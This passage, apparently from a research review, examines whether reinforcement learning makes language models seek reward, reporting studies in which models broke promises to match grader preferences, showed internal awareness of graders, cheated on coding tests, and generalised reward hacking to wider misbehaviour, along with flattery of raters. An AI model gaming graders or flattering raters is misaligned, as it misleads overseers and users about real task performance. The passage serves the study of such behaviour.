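| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

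In the first set of documents, OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, so the late version usually went against what it had learned its developers wanted. A fixed habit of finishing tasks cannot explain this, because it mostly kept its promise when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In this one setting, its behaviour nearly fits Turner's definition of a reward optimiser.

The gap between the rates is more informative than the rates. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, possibly because they drew attention to honesty. The test also cannot show whether the model seeks reward for its own sake or to achieve something else, such as avoiding changes to its parameters.

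Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from inside Anthropic's models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests that the representation helped the model earn reward.

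vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The effect did not appear. This was a course project, so it is modest evidence, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking. Differences in the models' abilities, or in the length and variety of their training, could explain the different results.

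### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Learning to exploit one grader can make a model respond more strongly to graders in general. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Swapping the preferences in the documents shifted the unmodified model's behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for the versions trained to cheat.

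The effects can also spread beyond tasks with a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, published in November 2025, in which training on open reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. They attribute this to the models coming to treat the grader's approval as a different target from completing the task. The reward came from automatic checks on programming tasks, not from human preferences, so the work does not show that ordinary chatbot training has this effect.

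Inoculation prompting partly prevents the spread. The training prompt describes the exploit as acceptable, so cheating no longer goes against the model's instructions. The model can earn the same reward for the same cheating but behave better elsewhere. This supports Turner's point that what a model learns depends on the computations behind a rewarded answer as well as on the reward. However, Højmark and colleagues note that inoculation can still leave unwanted behaviour.

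### Would a chatbot learn the same thing from human judgements?

The o3 results apply only indirectly to chatbots like InstructGPT. The run aimed to improve capabilities, probably with mostly checkable tasks, and OpenAI has not disclosed the algorithm. Højmark and colleagues chose coding for their tests because coding tasks often contain clear signs of what the grader checks, such as tests that the program must pass. A request for advice or a short story contains fewer such signs, so habits that please users may earn most of the available reward.

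However, if raters reward flattery or share a misconception, a policy that predicts their reactions can get a higher reward than one that tries to help. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can exploit this, but it treats a correction the same whether it comes from knowledge of history or from a prediction of the score.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that reward-seeking may depend on the setting. A model might follow simple habits in ordinary conversation but reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training. Their method could test this in a chatbot trained with PPO. Researchers would save versions of the chatbot during training on human preferences, teach copies of each version that the reward model gives high scores to the opposite of what users want, and measure whether the copies follow the reward model or the users in conversation.
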